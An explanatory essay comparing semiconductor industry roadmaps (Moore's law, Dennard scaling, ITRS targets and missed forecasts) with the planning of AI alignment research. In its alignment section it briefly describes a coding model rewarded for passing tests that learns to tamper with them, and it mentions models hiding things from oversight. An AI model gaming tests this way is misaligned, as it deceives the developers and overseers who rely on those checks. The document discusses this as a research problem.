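# Semiconductor roadmaps and the planning of AI alignment research

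## Chip scaling, technology roadmaps and alignment research

A technology roadmap states what a technology should achieve by given years and which problems engineers must solve to get there. Between 1992 and 2016, the semiconductor industry published a series of these roadmaps. Engineers from rival chipmakers wrote them together with equipment suppliers, universities and government laboratories, and each covered roughly the next fifteen years.

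AI alignment is a much younger field than chipmaking. Its researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when nobody can check every action. They work on many partial problems at once, with no agreed order among them. The chip industry's experience makes it easier to judge whether a shared roadmap would help these researchers and their funders.

### Transistors, Moore's law and nodes

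A transistor is an electrical switch. In the kind that microprocessors use, a voltage on one terminal, the gate, creates an electric field in the silicon beneath it, and that field turns the current between two other terminals on or off. Almost all modern chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-silicon), which pairs two opposite types of these transistors so that a circuit draws little power except while it switches.

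Moore's law concerns how many components fit on a chip, and it began as an argument about cost. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the early chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, pointed out in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but also makes the chip more likely to be defective. The cost per component therefore falls and then rises as components are added. In 1965 it was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components by 1975.

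Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, analyzed the causes of this growth. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) reports that the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or about 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "device and circuit cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on wiring and insulation. Moore saw no reason for chip area or line width to stop improving soon, but he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

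Most people now use "Moore's law" to mean this two-year version, but the chip industry did not always use it. The 1994 roadmap assumed a fourfold increase every three years, or a doubling every eighteen months. Moore's method mattered as much as the number. He split one trend into its causes and asked which would run out first, and roadmap committees later did the same with hundreds of engineers.

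A node is one generation of chip manufacturing. The 2005 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS) gives the older definition of a node as the smallest half-pitch of the metal lines on any product, where half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. Each new node cut the half-pitch to about 0.7 of its previous value, so the same circuit took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). Memory chips had the most closely spaced lines, and the rest of the industry followed their schedule. By 2005 processors and flash memory were shrinking on their own schedules, so no single number could describe the industry, and the ITRS committee dropped the term.

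Chipmakers kept naming generations in nanometres after the names had stopped matching any dimension on the chip. Frazzoli (2020), in *Semiconductor industry now "barely in the 18 nm generation" according to IEEE*, reported that the "5-nanometre" generation of that year was really the 18-nanometre node under the proper definition. In today's "2 nm-class" chips, the transistor gates sit about 48 nanometres apart, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Anyone who checks an old roadmap against later products therefore has to compare dimensions rather than names.

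### Dennard scaling

Moore's law doesn't cover speed or heat. A chip with twice as many transistors would give off twice as much heat if each transistor used the same power as before. For decades, engineers avoided this with a rule that Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) set out in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. They divide the voltage and every dimension of the transistor by a factor κ, and multiply by κ the concentration of added atoms that make the silicon conduct. The other quantities follow from these changes. The right-hand column below uses κ = 1.4, a typical step from one generation to the next.

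| Quantity | Change | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and insulator thickness | 1/κ | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 1/κ | 0.7 |
| Current | 1/κ | 0.7 |
| Switching delay | 1/κ | 0.7 |
| Power per circuit (voltage × current) | 1/κ² | 0.5 |
| Area per circuit | 1/κ² | 0.5 |
| Power per unit of chip area | 1 | 1 |

A transistor's power and area shrink together, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same however many transistors it holds. Dennard and colleagues tested this rule by building devices at two sizes, a factor of five apart, and found that their electrical behaviour matched closely once the voltage and current were rescaled. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) explains that each generation of chips could therefore double in complexity and run faster with no increase in power or cost.

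Manufacturers never followed the rule exactly. They held the supply voltage at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s to suit the rest of the computer, and power density kept rising even after they began to lower the voltage. The rule also had a flaw, which the 1974 paper acknowledged. Switching a transistor fully off takes the same change in gate voltage at any size, so a transistor that runs on a lower voltage has less margin and leaks more current when it is meant to be off.

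Voltage was hard to reduce below about 1 volt, and the insulator under the gate leaked badly once it was fewer than about seven atoms thick. The Shape of Code's 2026 blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007, when processor clock speeds stopped rising, although transistors continued to shrink. Chip planners had relied on the two trends as if they were one, even though a weakness in Dennard scaling had been on record for more than thirty years.

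### The sequence of shared roadmaps

A chipmaker could not keep up with Moore's law by itself, because it bought its materials and machines from other companies. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, reports that Moore and close associates responded to this problem by promoting the law across the industry and setting up roadmaps to fix the direction and pace of everyone's work. It also attributes part of Intel's later dominance to how the company handled the roadmaps, which suggests that a shared roadmap can benefit some of its contributors more than others.

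*International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) gives an insider account of the early roadmaps. SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers, grew out of industry-wide planning workshops held from June 1987 to March 1988. In April 1991 a federal advisory committee and the White House science office held a workshop called MicroTech 2000 to consider whether the United States could reach a 0.12-micrometre process by 2000, about one generation ahead of forecasts. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, then took over, and in November 1992 it brought about 200 people to Irving, Texas, to draft a roadmap extending to 2007. This became the first National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS), and further editions followed in 1994 and 1997.

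In 1998 the association invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the NTRS became the ITRS. The last ITRS edition is dated 2015 but came out in 2016, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. By then the roadmap had expanded well beyond CMOS. In May 2016 the engineering society IEEE started a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) (IEEE, *What is the IRDS?*). The latest edition listed in IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* is a 2025 update.

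Two early choices shaped the roadmaps. The 1992 participants considered only mainstream silicon CMOS. In 1994 the coordinating committee assumed that Moore's law would hold for another fifteen years. Spencer and Seidel report that many experts doubted this, but the committee kept the assumption because nobody could agree on how fast progress would slow.

### Targets, dependencies and routes

Roadmap tables easily mix what an industry should reach (a target) with what somebody expects to happen (a forecast), since both appear as a number under a year. For example, the 2005 ITRS gave 2012 as the year when 450-millimetre wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, would enter volume production. Larger wafers yield more chips for each pass through the factory. The ITRS committee explained that the date came from an economic model and was meant more to make the working groups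 study the technical problems of the change than to predict when it would happen.

The change to 450mm wafers never came. McGrath (2017), in *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon*, reported that the joint research programme of Intel, TSMC, Samsung and others had quietly wound down. The 2012 date was wrong as a forecast. It is much harder to judge as a target, because that depends on whether the preparatory work was worth its cost. In practice, the roadmap's dates served as both forecasts and targets. The ITRS committee conceded that the roadmap was to some extent a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies measured themselves against one another by its dates.

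The wafer case also involves a dependency, meaning that one result cannot be reached, or is of no use, without another. A chipmaker cannot use a 450-millimetre wafer until suppliers build machines that accept it, and suppliers have little reason to build them until enough chipmakers commit. A dependency map is a diagram or table that shows these dependencies for a whole field.

A route is one of several technical ways to reach the same goal. Lithography has had many. It prints a circuit's pattern onto silicon by projecting light or other radiation through a patterned mask onto a sensitive coating, the resist. When the SEMATECH planners considered how to print 0.35-micrometre features, they listed several routes, each using a different kind of radiation, X-rays among them. They then worked out the dependencies of each route, meaning the masks, resists and measuring tools it would need. They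 did not develop the idea of extending an existing optical method, the I-line, down to that size, which the industry settled on only in 1994.

Routes with separate dependencies are prone to lock-in, where people keep investing in a route because others do, even when they could choose a better one. If every resist maker works on one kind of radiation, the next machine builder has good reason to choose it too, whatever its merits. A published roadmap could make this worse by letting everyone see which route others plan to take. The ITRS committee saw this danger, and it described the solutions in its tables as examples only and disclaimed any wish to favour known ideas over new ones. The disclaimer is evidence of what the committee intended, but not of how readers used the tables.

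### What alignment research works on

Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs score well on some measure. The measure stands in for what people want, and a model can score well without doing what they want. If developers reward a coding system for passing tests, it may learn to write correct programs or to tamper with the tests. This problem matters more for agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little human oversight.

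*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as making or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. The paper sets out research priorities and drew on more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries. Researchers divide the alignment problem into parts that they can work on separately. Specification means stating the desired behaviour precisely enough to train and test for it. Scalable oversight means checking work that people cannot judge unaided, such as a program too long for anyone to read. Interpretability researchers try to understand a model's internal workings so that they don't have to rely on its outputs alone. Researchers who study generalisation ask whether good behaviour in training carries over to new situations.

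Finally, evaluation means measuring how a model behaves or would behave. Song and colleagues note that tests of an AI system's values can give very different results after simple changes in experimental design. They treat control, which means monitoring a finished system and stepping in when it misbehaves, as a separate area, although the two overlap in practice.

Funders want to know which of these to tackle first because they cannot pay for everything and capabilities keep advancing. Song and colleagues call for faster investment so that safety research can keep pace with commercial development. Funders can waste money by missing a dependency between research areas or by assuming one that does not exist. Suppose that no oversight method deserves trust until interpretability tools can show whether a model is hiding something. A funder who backed oversight alone would then pay for methods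 that nobody could rely on. But if that dependency is not real, funders who hold back oversight work while they wait for interpretability would lose years unnecessarily.

Chip engineers could be confident that a new exposure machine would need a resist, and they could measure progress in micrometres and in cost per square centimetre. Alignment has no agreed equivalent. Song and colleagues describe the precise measurement of AI risk as an open research area, and find that different authors divide up the field in incompatible ways. In this respect alignment may be closer to basic science. Spencer and Seidel admit that basic scientists tend to believe nobody can predict their work well enough to draw a roadmap of it.

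Chip roadmaps show that fierce competitors can plan research together when the results help all of them. Song and colleagues expect some AI safety work to help all competitors in this way, and compare it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a shared map of alignment subproblems and their dependencies could guide funding without entrenching mistaken assumptions. The semiconductor roadmaps show how their writers chose targets and what they took for granted. Comparing the roadmaps' dates with later products gives a measure of their accuracy, and the histories of particular technologies show what planners did when they could not tell which route would succeed. Economists and historians have tried to establish whether the roadmaps changed the pace of progress or merely recorded it, which is harder to determine. Formal models help identify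 when funding several routes at once is worthwhile. The record for alignment is shorter and consists of the maps researchers have already drawn, what happened to the assumptions behind earlier plans, and how funders now choose projects.

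## How the chip industry wrote its roadmap

### The 1992 workshop

In the early 1990s American chipmakers feared that Japanese competition would put them out of business. Gordon Moore, chairman of Intel and head of the Semiconductor Industry Association's technology committee, came up with the idea of a roadmap for the whole industry. His committee wanted it to cover five generations of chips, up to 2007, even though a typical product lasted only three years. The earlier MicroTech 2000 workshop had planned for one generation.

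Two accounts describe how the chip industry wrote its roadmap. One is by Spencer and Seidel. The other, in Garcia's *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (1997), is based on interviews with four participants. All four worked for SEMATECH and one was Seidel, so the accounts are not independent. They are good evidence of how the organisers worked and what they intended, but neither the accounts nor the roadmaps can show whether companies acted differently as a result or whether chips improved faster.

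The work began with a short table of overall numbers for each generation, such as the smallest feature on a chip and the cost of processing a wafer. The figures for feature size and complexity continued past trends. Eleven technical working groups then each took one area, such as lithography, interconnect (the wiring between transistors), packaging, or chip design and testing. Each group wrote a draft, called a strawman, and revised it with its members. Before the workshop, the organisers sent out a revised draft and highlighted the issues that still needed discussion.

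About 200 people then met for three days in November 1992, although the *Sensors for process control Focus Team report* puts the number at 179. They opened with a joint session, then split into working groups. The groups also had to exchange information, as lithography did with interconnect and materials. Joint and separate sessions alternated until the groups agreed or the final session arrived, when everyone debated in the open. The association published the results in 1993 as two reports, which it gave away worldwide even though the purpose was to keep American companies ahead of foreign ones.

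### What changed in 1994

The association repeated the exercise two years later with a simpler organisation. A single coordinating group, chaired by Owen Williams of Motorola, replaced three committees. Several of its members were responsible for the overall numbers, and others mentored particular working groups. The number of working groups fell from eleven to eight, because three groups for factories and equipment merged into one and the device group absorbed the computer simulation group.

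Almost 300 people attended the 1994 workshop in Boulder, Colorado, but it lasted only one day. Most of the bargaining had moved from the open meeting to the working groups, which settled their differences beforehand. At the workshop, the chairs presented the groups' conclusions and the audience debated them.

A roadmap that divides a field into separate subproblems can easily miss a need that they all share, and the organisers took several editions to find a place for such needs. Dust and chemical contamination can ruin a chip at almost any step, yet the 1992 reports contained no separate roadmap for avoiding it. In 1994 the organisers asked all eight groups to assess contamination and measurement within their own areas. By the time of *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997), the Semiconductor Industry Association had created "crosscut" groups for defects, measurement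 and simulation, and most of the other chapters included a section on what their areas needed from such groups.

The coordinators also tried to keep the roadmap separate from funding decisions. In an interview for Solid State Technology's *Semiconductor Industry Association Roadmap*, Williams said they had steered the working groups away from "the politics of funding" and from ranking programmes because they wanted "pure technical input". A different group within the association worked on how to implement the roadmap. The separation was never complete, since anyone who knows which requirements have no solution also has a good idea where the money should go.

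Spencer and Seidel put the cost of the roadmap at about $1 million a year, compared with about $750,000 for all eight volumes of the National Research Council's 1986 survey of physics. The roadmap figure probably leaves out the engineers' own time, since it comes to roughly $3,300 for each person at the 1994 workshop, which would not pay for much of a process that took several months. Later contributors were volunteers, and there were many more of them, with 839 in 2001 and 1,288 in 2005, according to the ITRS committee. A little over half of the 2005 contributors worked for chipmakers and about a fifth for their suppliers. Schubert (2007) points out in *Technology Roadmapping in der Halbleiterindustrie* that no formal procedure governed who joined and that recognised experts put themselves forward.

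### How a few numbers became many requirements

The overall table gave all the working groups the same starting point. Some of the figures from the 1992 version are below. A logic gate here is a small circuit of a few transistors.

| | 1992 | 2001 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature (micrometres) | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Logic gates per chip | 300,000 | 5 million | 20 million |
| Size of a logic chip (mm²) | 250 | 800 | 1,250 |
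| Cost of processing a wafer (per cm²) | $4.00 | $3.70 | $3.50 |

The 2001 column gave the lithography group several problems, including how to print features 0.18 micrometres wide over a large area. The area had to be large because an exposure machine prints one rectangle at a time, and the whole 800 mm² chip would normally have to fit inside that rectangle.

For the interconnect group, the same column meant wiring 5 million logic gates, or about 625,000 per square centimetre, five times as many as in 1992. The wires would have to become thinner, which depended on what the lithography group could print, or lie in more layers, which required a flat surface. SEMATECH's planners had already concluded that a chip with more than two layers of metal would need an additional step to flatten the insulation between them.

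The groups also shared a cost budget. Spencer and Seidel describe the 1992 roadmap as the first in the industry to treat production cost as a key measure. The organisers divided the cost per square centimetre among the main manufacturing steps, with 35 percent for lithography, 25 percent for metal layers and etching, 20 percent for cleaning, 15 percent for furnaces and implants, and 5 percent for measurement.

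In the 2001 column, that leaves about $1.30 per square centimetre for lithography and 93 cents for metal layers and etching. If the shares stayed the same, the lithography budget would fall from $1.40 in 1992 to about $1.23 in 2007, while features shrank to a fifth of their 1992 size. A machine that printed fine enough lines at twice the price would miss the target unless another group gave up part of its share.

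Comparing the areas could also expose a mismatch between them. The 1992 participants concluded that investment in manufacturing was out of balance with investment in design, testing and packaging. Being able to manufacture more complex chips is of little use if nobody has time to design them. According to the National Academies' *Defining a Decade* (1997), the complexity of chips was growing by about 60 percent a year and the productivity of their designers by about 20 percent, so the ratio of complexity to productivity rose by about a third every year.

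Later committees made these links more formal. *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2000), a set of tables from that year's ITRS update, lists the group responsible for each overall number. The lithography group was responsible for the area of one exposure, the interconnect group for the number of wiring layers, and the packaging group for the spacing of the contacts at the edge of the chip.

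From 2001, a working group could also name one of the overall numbers as the "driver" of a row in its own table. For example, transistor gate length could drive the row for how precisely manufacturers must control that length. If the committee brought the driver forward by a year, the dependent row moved with it unless the group objected. The linked tables made the ITRS a dependency map.

*ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), written by the chair of the 2001 roadmap's design group, reproduces linked numbers from the 1999 edition. The starting point for 2005 was a half-pitch of 100 nanometres in memory chips. To match it, manufacturers would have to place each printed layer within 35 nanometres of its correct position over the layer below. Processor gates would be 65 nanometres long, with an error of no more than 6 nanometres, and the insulator beneath them would be the equivalent of 1.0 to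 1.5 nanometres thick.

A new date could spread through this system much faster than engineers could check whether it was realistic. In 2000 the committee considered three schedules and used the most aggressive one to update the overall tables. Some working groups' tables did not reflect it, and the committee acknowledged that the published numbers were inconsistent.

The ITRS committee described the overall targets as a "top-down business incentive" to offset the working groups' tendency to be conservative. The targets rested partly on the economic case for keeping up the historical pace, and they applied only to the industry's leaders. A date in the tables normally meant the year when two companies had reached volume production, so it could be correct even if most factories were years behind.

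Chip planners could work out many of these dependencies with geometry or simple accounting. People mapping alignment research would have to argue for each dependency and record how confident they were in it.

### Cell colours and the red brick wall

The colour of each cell in the tables showed how close engineers were to meeting the requirement. The labels changed between the 1999 edition, which Burggraaf (2000) described in *1999 ITRS*, and the 2001 edition.

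| Colour | 1999 label | 2001 meaning |
|---|---|---|
| White | Solutions exist | Engineers know a manufacturable solution and are optimising it |
| Yellow | Solutions being pursued | Engineers know a manufacturable solution |
| Red | No known solutions | Engineers know no manufacturable solution |

Yellow therefore stood for a stronger claim in 2001 than in 1999, so anyone who counts yellow cells across editions could mistake a change of wording for progress. In 2005 the committee added a fourth category for interim solutions, which would allow production to start on time but with workarounds at first.

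The "red brick wall" was the point where red cells filled the tables. In the 1999 edition this happened beyond the 100-nanometre node, which the committee expected in 2005. Paolo Gargini of Intel, who chaired the roadmap committee, told Burggraaf that the industry would then have to replace the silicon dioxide insulator under the gate and the silicon gate. Manufacturers had used these materials since the 1960s. Changes of this size normally took ten years or more to develop and introduce, and 2005 was only about six years away. Gargini added that the wall meant the end of the existing approach to scaling, but that the industry would continue.

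Two years later the committee warned that the industry could reach the wall as early as 2003. The wall was still at about the same feature size, and the warning probably changed mostly because the date for 100-nanometre lines had moved from 2005 to 2003 between the two editions. Faster progress had left researchers with less time to find the new materials.

Red cells were more seriously ambiguous because they covered two situations, as the committee recognised. In some cases, experts agreed that the industry would eventually reach the value, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any solution proposed so far. In others, they agreed that the industry would never reach it, either because a workaround would make it irrelevant or because progress would stop. A map of alignment subproblems would have to mark these two kinds of problem differently, because a funder would want to support research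 on the first and look for a way around the second.

Readers also overlooked the colours. The 2001 committee complained that people tended to treat any number in the roadmap as certain to come true, and in 2005 it said that red numbers were warnings and should not be used as targets. But Kahng, an insider, had defined a red brick as a "technology requirement" with no known solution, or alternatively as anything that requires billions of dollars of research. Kahng's slides also list "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in the roadmap process.

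### Charts of candidate solutions

The requirement tables set out what the industry needed. By 1997 most chapters of the roadmap also included charts of "potential solutions", which showed how the industry might meet those needs. The lithography chapter had separate charts for exposure machines, resists and masks, so a reader could check whether every part of an approach was under development.

Schubert describes the best-known of these charts, from the lithography chapter of the 2005 edition. A line slopes down across the page to show the feature size falling over time, from 65 nanometres in 2007 to 16 nanometres in 2019. Horizontal bars represent the competing technologies, and their colours indicate how close each is to production. For each generation, the chart also marks a period labelled "narrow options", when the industry should reduce the list of candidates:

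| Generation | Period for narrowing the options | Start of production |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nanometres | 2007–2008 | 2010 |
| 32 nanometres | 2008–2010 | 2013 |

In both cases the decision period ends two or three years before production begins, which is roughly when equipment makers had to deliver early versions of their machines. The chart for 45 nanometres still had several candidates, from an extension of existing optical methods to two radically different technologies. Schubert notes that companies were already spending heavily to develop and promote their preferred options before the decision period began.

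The people involved disagreed about whether a roadmap should choose between technologies. Garcia, drawing on the 1992 participants, calls technology roadmaps a way of "picking winners and losers of technologies, not companies". The ITRS committee's disclaimer that its solutions were only examples suggests the opposite view. The charts fit Garcia's description better, because narrowing the options by 2008 means dropping some of them. But a decision date also gives companies a reason to keep working on several candidates until then. In 1994, for example, the lithography group expected that the industry would eventually have to abandon optical methods but declined to name a preferred successor.

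### Assumptions built into the roadmap

The roadmaps set out what the industry needed, in the ITRS committee's words, "to continue to stay on Moore's Law and the other trends", which included a fall of about 25 percent a year in the cost of each function on a chip. The working groups could report that a requirement had no solution, but their task did not include considering whether the industry should aim for a slower pace. Yan Borodovsky, who led advanced lithography at Intel, likewise wrote on a conference slide, quoted by Schubert, that Moore's law sets the common goals and roadmaps "are there to debate the Path".

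The 1994 decision to keep assuming Moore's law shows how a search for consensus can favour an existing trend. The assumption had some technical support, since researchers had already demonstrated a transistor close to the 0.07-micrometre size that the roadmap set for 2010. The experts who objected were worried mainly about the pace and the cost. But the coordinating committee needed a number for every column of its table, and there was no agreed slower rate, so it used the historical trend, and the table did not show the experts' doubts.

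The committee could have published a second, slower schedule next to the first. The three schedules of 2000 partly did this, but they differed only in how soon the next generations would arrive. After that, all three had features shrinking to 0.7 of their size every three years.

Restricting the roadmap to mainstream CMOS was practical because CMOS accounted for more than 75 percent of the world's semiconductor consumption in 2001. Garcia argues that a roadmap needs boundaries to provide a framework, as long as they do not stop innovation. The working groups could also link their tables because they were all describing the same kind of chip. The disadvantage was that the tables had no row for a rival to CMOS and no deadline for deciding about one.

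By 2001 the roadmap's fifteen-year forecast included transistors with a channel about 9 nanometres long, which challenged even the most optimistic projections for CMOS. The committee also found it hard to imagine how the industry could afford another fifteen years of rising factory costs. Nine years after the first workshop, it therefore began to cover devices that might replace CMOS, and it gave them a separate chapter in 2005.

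## Roadmap forecasts compared with what happened

### The 1992 and 1994 tables

The 1992 roadmap extended to 2007, so its forecasts are now easy to check. The table below compares the 1992 and 1994 forecasts, which Spencer and Seidel reproduce, with the outcomes. Feature-size outcomes are the half-pitch of memory chips.

| Quantity | Year | 1992 forecast | 1994 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
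| Smallest feature (nm) | 2001 | 180 | 180 | 130 |
| | 2004 | 120 | 130 | 90 |
| | 2007 | 100 | 100 | about 65 |
| Area of a processor (mm²) | 2001 | 800 | – | 140 to 310 |
| | 2004 | 1,000 | – | levelled off |
| | 2007 | 1,250 | – | levelled off |
| Bits per memory chip (billions) | 2001, 2004, 2007 | 1, 4, 16 | 1, 4, 16 | growth slowed |
| Wafer diameter (mm) | 2001 to 2007 | 200 to 400 | 300 | 300 |

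*2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002) gives the feature size and processor areas for 2001. The 2004 feature size comes from *配線* (STRJ, 2004), the wiring chapter of a report by Japan's roadmap committee. The chapter confirms that 90-nanometre chips were then in volume production. The 2007 feature size is less certain because it is the ITRS committee's own estimate from 2005.

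Features shrank faster than the 1994 committee expected. The 130-nanometre generation arrived in 2001 instead of 2004, and the next two generations were also three to four years early. The committee had assumed that each generation would take three years, but Kahng puts the actual interval at two. The half-pitch therefore fell by 15.9 percent a year instead of 10.9 percent. Over six years, the faster rate shrinks features to about a third of their original size instead of half.

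In the 2001 edition, the committee expected memory chips to return to a three-year cycle. Kahng cautioned, "so we have said before". This time the forecast held, at least for the next generation, and the industry's lead over the 1994 roadmap stopped growing.

The committee also overreacted to the faster pace. In 1999 it expected processors to match the half-pitch of memory chips in 2015. Two years later it moved the date to 2004, when both would reach 90 nanometres. But STRJ's figure for processors in 2004 was 107 nanometres, and its tables still showed processors behind memory chips in 2009.

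The forecasts of chip area were much too high. The 1992 forecast for 2001 was 800 mm², but the processors in the 2001 roadmap measured 140 mm² for desktop computers and 310 mm² for servers. Allan and colleagues explain that power and cost had come to limit their size. An exact comparison is difficult because some of the 1992 figures describe a generation at maturity rather than in its first year, but 800 mm² is more than twice the area of even the server chips.

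Cost also held back memory chips. Both early roadmaps forecast that the capacity of these chips would quadruple every three years. Sandia, an American national laboratory, reported in 2013 that ordinary memory chips were getting smaller for economic reasons. Engineers had reduced the area of each memory cell from about 12 to about 6 times the square of the half-pitch, but this only partly made up for the smaller chips.

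The 1994 committee was right about 300-millimetre wafers but wrong to expect another increase after that. In January 2005, Solid State Technology's *ITRS Special Report* (2005) reported that the date for the next size, probably 450 millimetres, had moved forward a year to 2014. The 2005 edition then moved it to 2012, but the change never happened.

*Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017) compared five editions of the roadmap, from 1992 to 2001, with data on actual processors. Gate lengths shrank faster than any of the projections, while chip area and clock frequency levelled off much earlier than forecast. Khan attributes the faster progress to intense competition over processor speed. Chipmakers got ahead of the roadmap by lowering voltage more slowly than Dennard scaling required, which made their chips faster but also increased power consumption. They therefore beat the early forecasts partly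 by using up the power budget that chips would need to meet later ones.

### Clock frequency

A processor's clock frequency is the number of steps it takes per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. The roadmap's short-range forecasts of clock frequency were accurate at first. In 1999 the committee forecast 2.1 GHz for 2001, and the trade site Design & Reuse reported in 2001 that chipmakers were reaching this speed. The 2001 edition's forecast for 2003 was within 4 percent of the value the committee used two years later.

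The long-range forecasts were very different. The table gives them in gigahertz for three editions. The 2007 edition started at 4.7 GHz and assumed growth of 8 percent a year, which gives the later values in its column.

| Year | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 3.1 | 3.0 | – |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 23.0 | 7.5 |
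| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.4 |
| 2018 | – | 53.2 | 11.0 |

The roadmap's 2003 edition forecast a clock speed of 20 GHz for 2012, which was five to seven times too high. Processors levelled off at about 3 GHz in 2004, according to Sandia. Gropp, in *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling*, puts the practical limit since 2006 at around 4 GHz. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) mentions one 4.7 GHz processor as a probable exception.

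The 2003 forecast was for processor clock speeds to rise from 2.98 GHz to 53.2 GHz in fifteen years, an average of about 21 percent a year. The predicted growth was about 33 percent a year until 2007 and 17 percent after that. The committee had chosen 17 percent as its target for transistor speed because transistors had historically improved at that rate. It assumed that processors would speed up as fast as their transistors.

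#### Why clock speeds stopped rising

The main obstacle was heat. The power that a circuit uses in switching is roughly

P = αCFV²

where α is the share of the circuit that switches in an average cycle, C is its capacitance (how much charge it must move for each volt), F is the clock frequency and V is the voltage. Under ideal Dennard scaling, the changes in the number of transistors per unit of area, capacitance, frequency and voltage cancel out, since 2 × 0.7 × 1.4 × 0.7² is about 1.

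Allan and colleagues report that voltage actually fell only to 0.85 times its previous value in each generation, and that frequency doubled. Substituting these numbers gives 2 × 0.7 × 2 × 0.85², or about 2. Each generation therefore gave off roughly twice as much heat per square centimetre as the one before.

Sandia found that power density rose about a thousandfold between 1975 and 2005. Cheap air cooling could handle roughly 100 watts per chip, and processors had reached that limit by 2004. Leakage also kept engineers from lowering the voltage quickly.

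Chipmakers began putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. Khan points out that only some tasks can run on many cores at once, and that few programmers know how to divide them well. The National Research Council found that the speed of a single task improved by more than 50 percent a year until about 2004, and more slowly after that.

#### Three growth rates

The committee cut its assumed growth rate twice. Small differences in an annual rate become large over the fifteen years of a roadmap:

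| Assumed growth per year | Increase over 15 years |
|---|---|
| 17 percent | about 11 times |
| 8 percent | about 3 times |
| 4 percent | about 1.8 times |

The ITRS cut its forecast for clock speed growth to 8 percent a year in 2007, three years after clock speeds had stopped rising. A note in the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007) attributes the cut to the recent slowdown and the need to keep chips below 200 watts. The committee continued to assume 17 percent a year for individual transistors. Sandia judged even the 8 percent rate too aggressive and says the final cut, to 4.3 percent, came in 2012. But Sebastian Nickel, who studied how well the industry had foreseen these problems, found a rate of about 4 percent in the 2011 edition.

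Sandia also found that the older forecasts had been right about the basic speed of transistors. But they left out the limits on a whole chip, which reduced the clock frequency of real processors by about a factor of ten.

#### What the committee already knew

Nickel compared the reasons that successive editions of the roadmap gave for why clock frequency could no longer double in each generation. The 2001 edition gave three reasons, and the 2003 and 2005 editions gave four. The committee did not add a limit on total chip power to the list until 2007. Nickel found the delay puzzling because engineers had understood leakage for decades, and the 2001 roadmap had discussed it.

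The earlier editions did discuss heat. Allan and colleagues, summarising the 2001 edition, warned that by 2016 processors built with existing techniques would exceed their power limits by a factor of more than 25. They also expected a move to multiple cores. Heat was among the reasons given for slower clocks, but only as an argument against one design technique, which splits the work into ever shorter steps.

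The committee had recognised the problem but did not account for it in the clock forecast. The 2001 tables projected that clock speed would rise 17-fold by 2016, while the maximum power of a high-performance chip would rise only from 130 to 288 watts. The roadmap was meant to connect the requirements of different groups, but it missed this dependency between clock speed and power.

The committee then made the inconsistency worse. Between 2001 and 2003, it raised the clock forecast for 2007 from 6.7 to 9.3 GHz. It also planned a slower reduction in voltage. The 2001 tables gave 0.7 volts for 2007, while STRJ's calculations from the 2003 edition use 1.1 volts. By the formula above, the two changes together multiply the switching power of a given circuit by about 3.4.

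The unrealistic clock forecasts also placed demands on the people responsible for other parts of the roadmap. Allan and colleagues explain that engineers had interpreted the trend in clock frequency as a requirement for transistor speed, which led to very thin insulators and high leakage. Kahng's slides show that holding to 17 percent a year would increase leakage in high-performance transistors a thousandfold between 2001 and 2016.

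Kahng's slides include a slower forecast, a scenario from 2000 in which clock speeds rose only because gates became shorter, with no further innovation in design. It started at 0.6 GHz in 1999 and doubled every four years until 2005, then every six years, which gives 3.4 GHz in 2011 and 4.8 GHz in 2014. For the 2010s, this was far closer to the truth than the published forecasts. That was partly luck, since the scenario's value for 2003 was 1.2 GHz, less than half the actual speed.

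### Insulators that kept slipping

The forecasts for clock frequency failed because frequency levelled off. For insulating materials and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the expected date slipped year after year.

The wires on a chip are so close together that neighbouring wires store charge between them, which slows signals and wastes power. The size of this effect depends on the insulator's dielectric constant, k. Silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, has a k of about 4, while air has a k of 1. The industry wanted "low-k" materials somewhere in between. Monnig (2003), in *Interconnects, an Overview and Critical Review*, listed when each edition expected them, under the title "Roadmap 'creep'":

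| Edition | k of about 2.5 | k of about 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2000 | about 2003 |
| 1998 update | 2000 or later | about 2002 |
| 1999 | early 2004 | 2006 |
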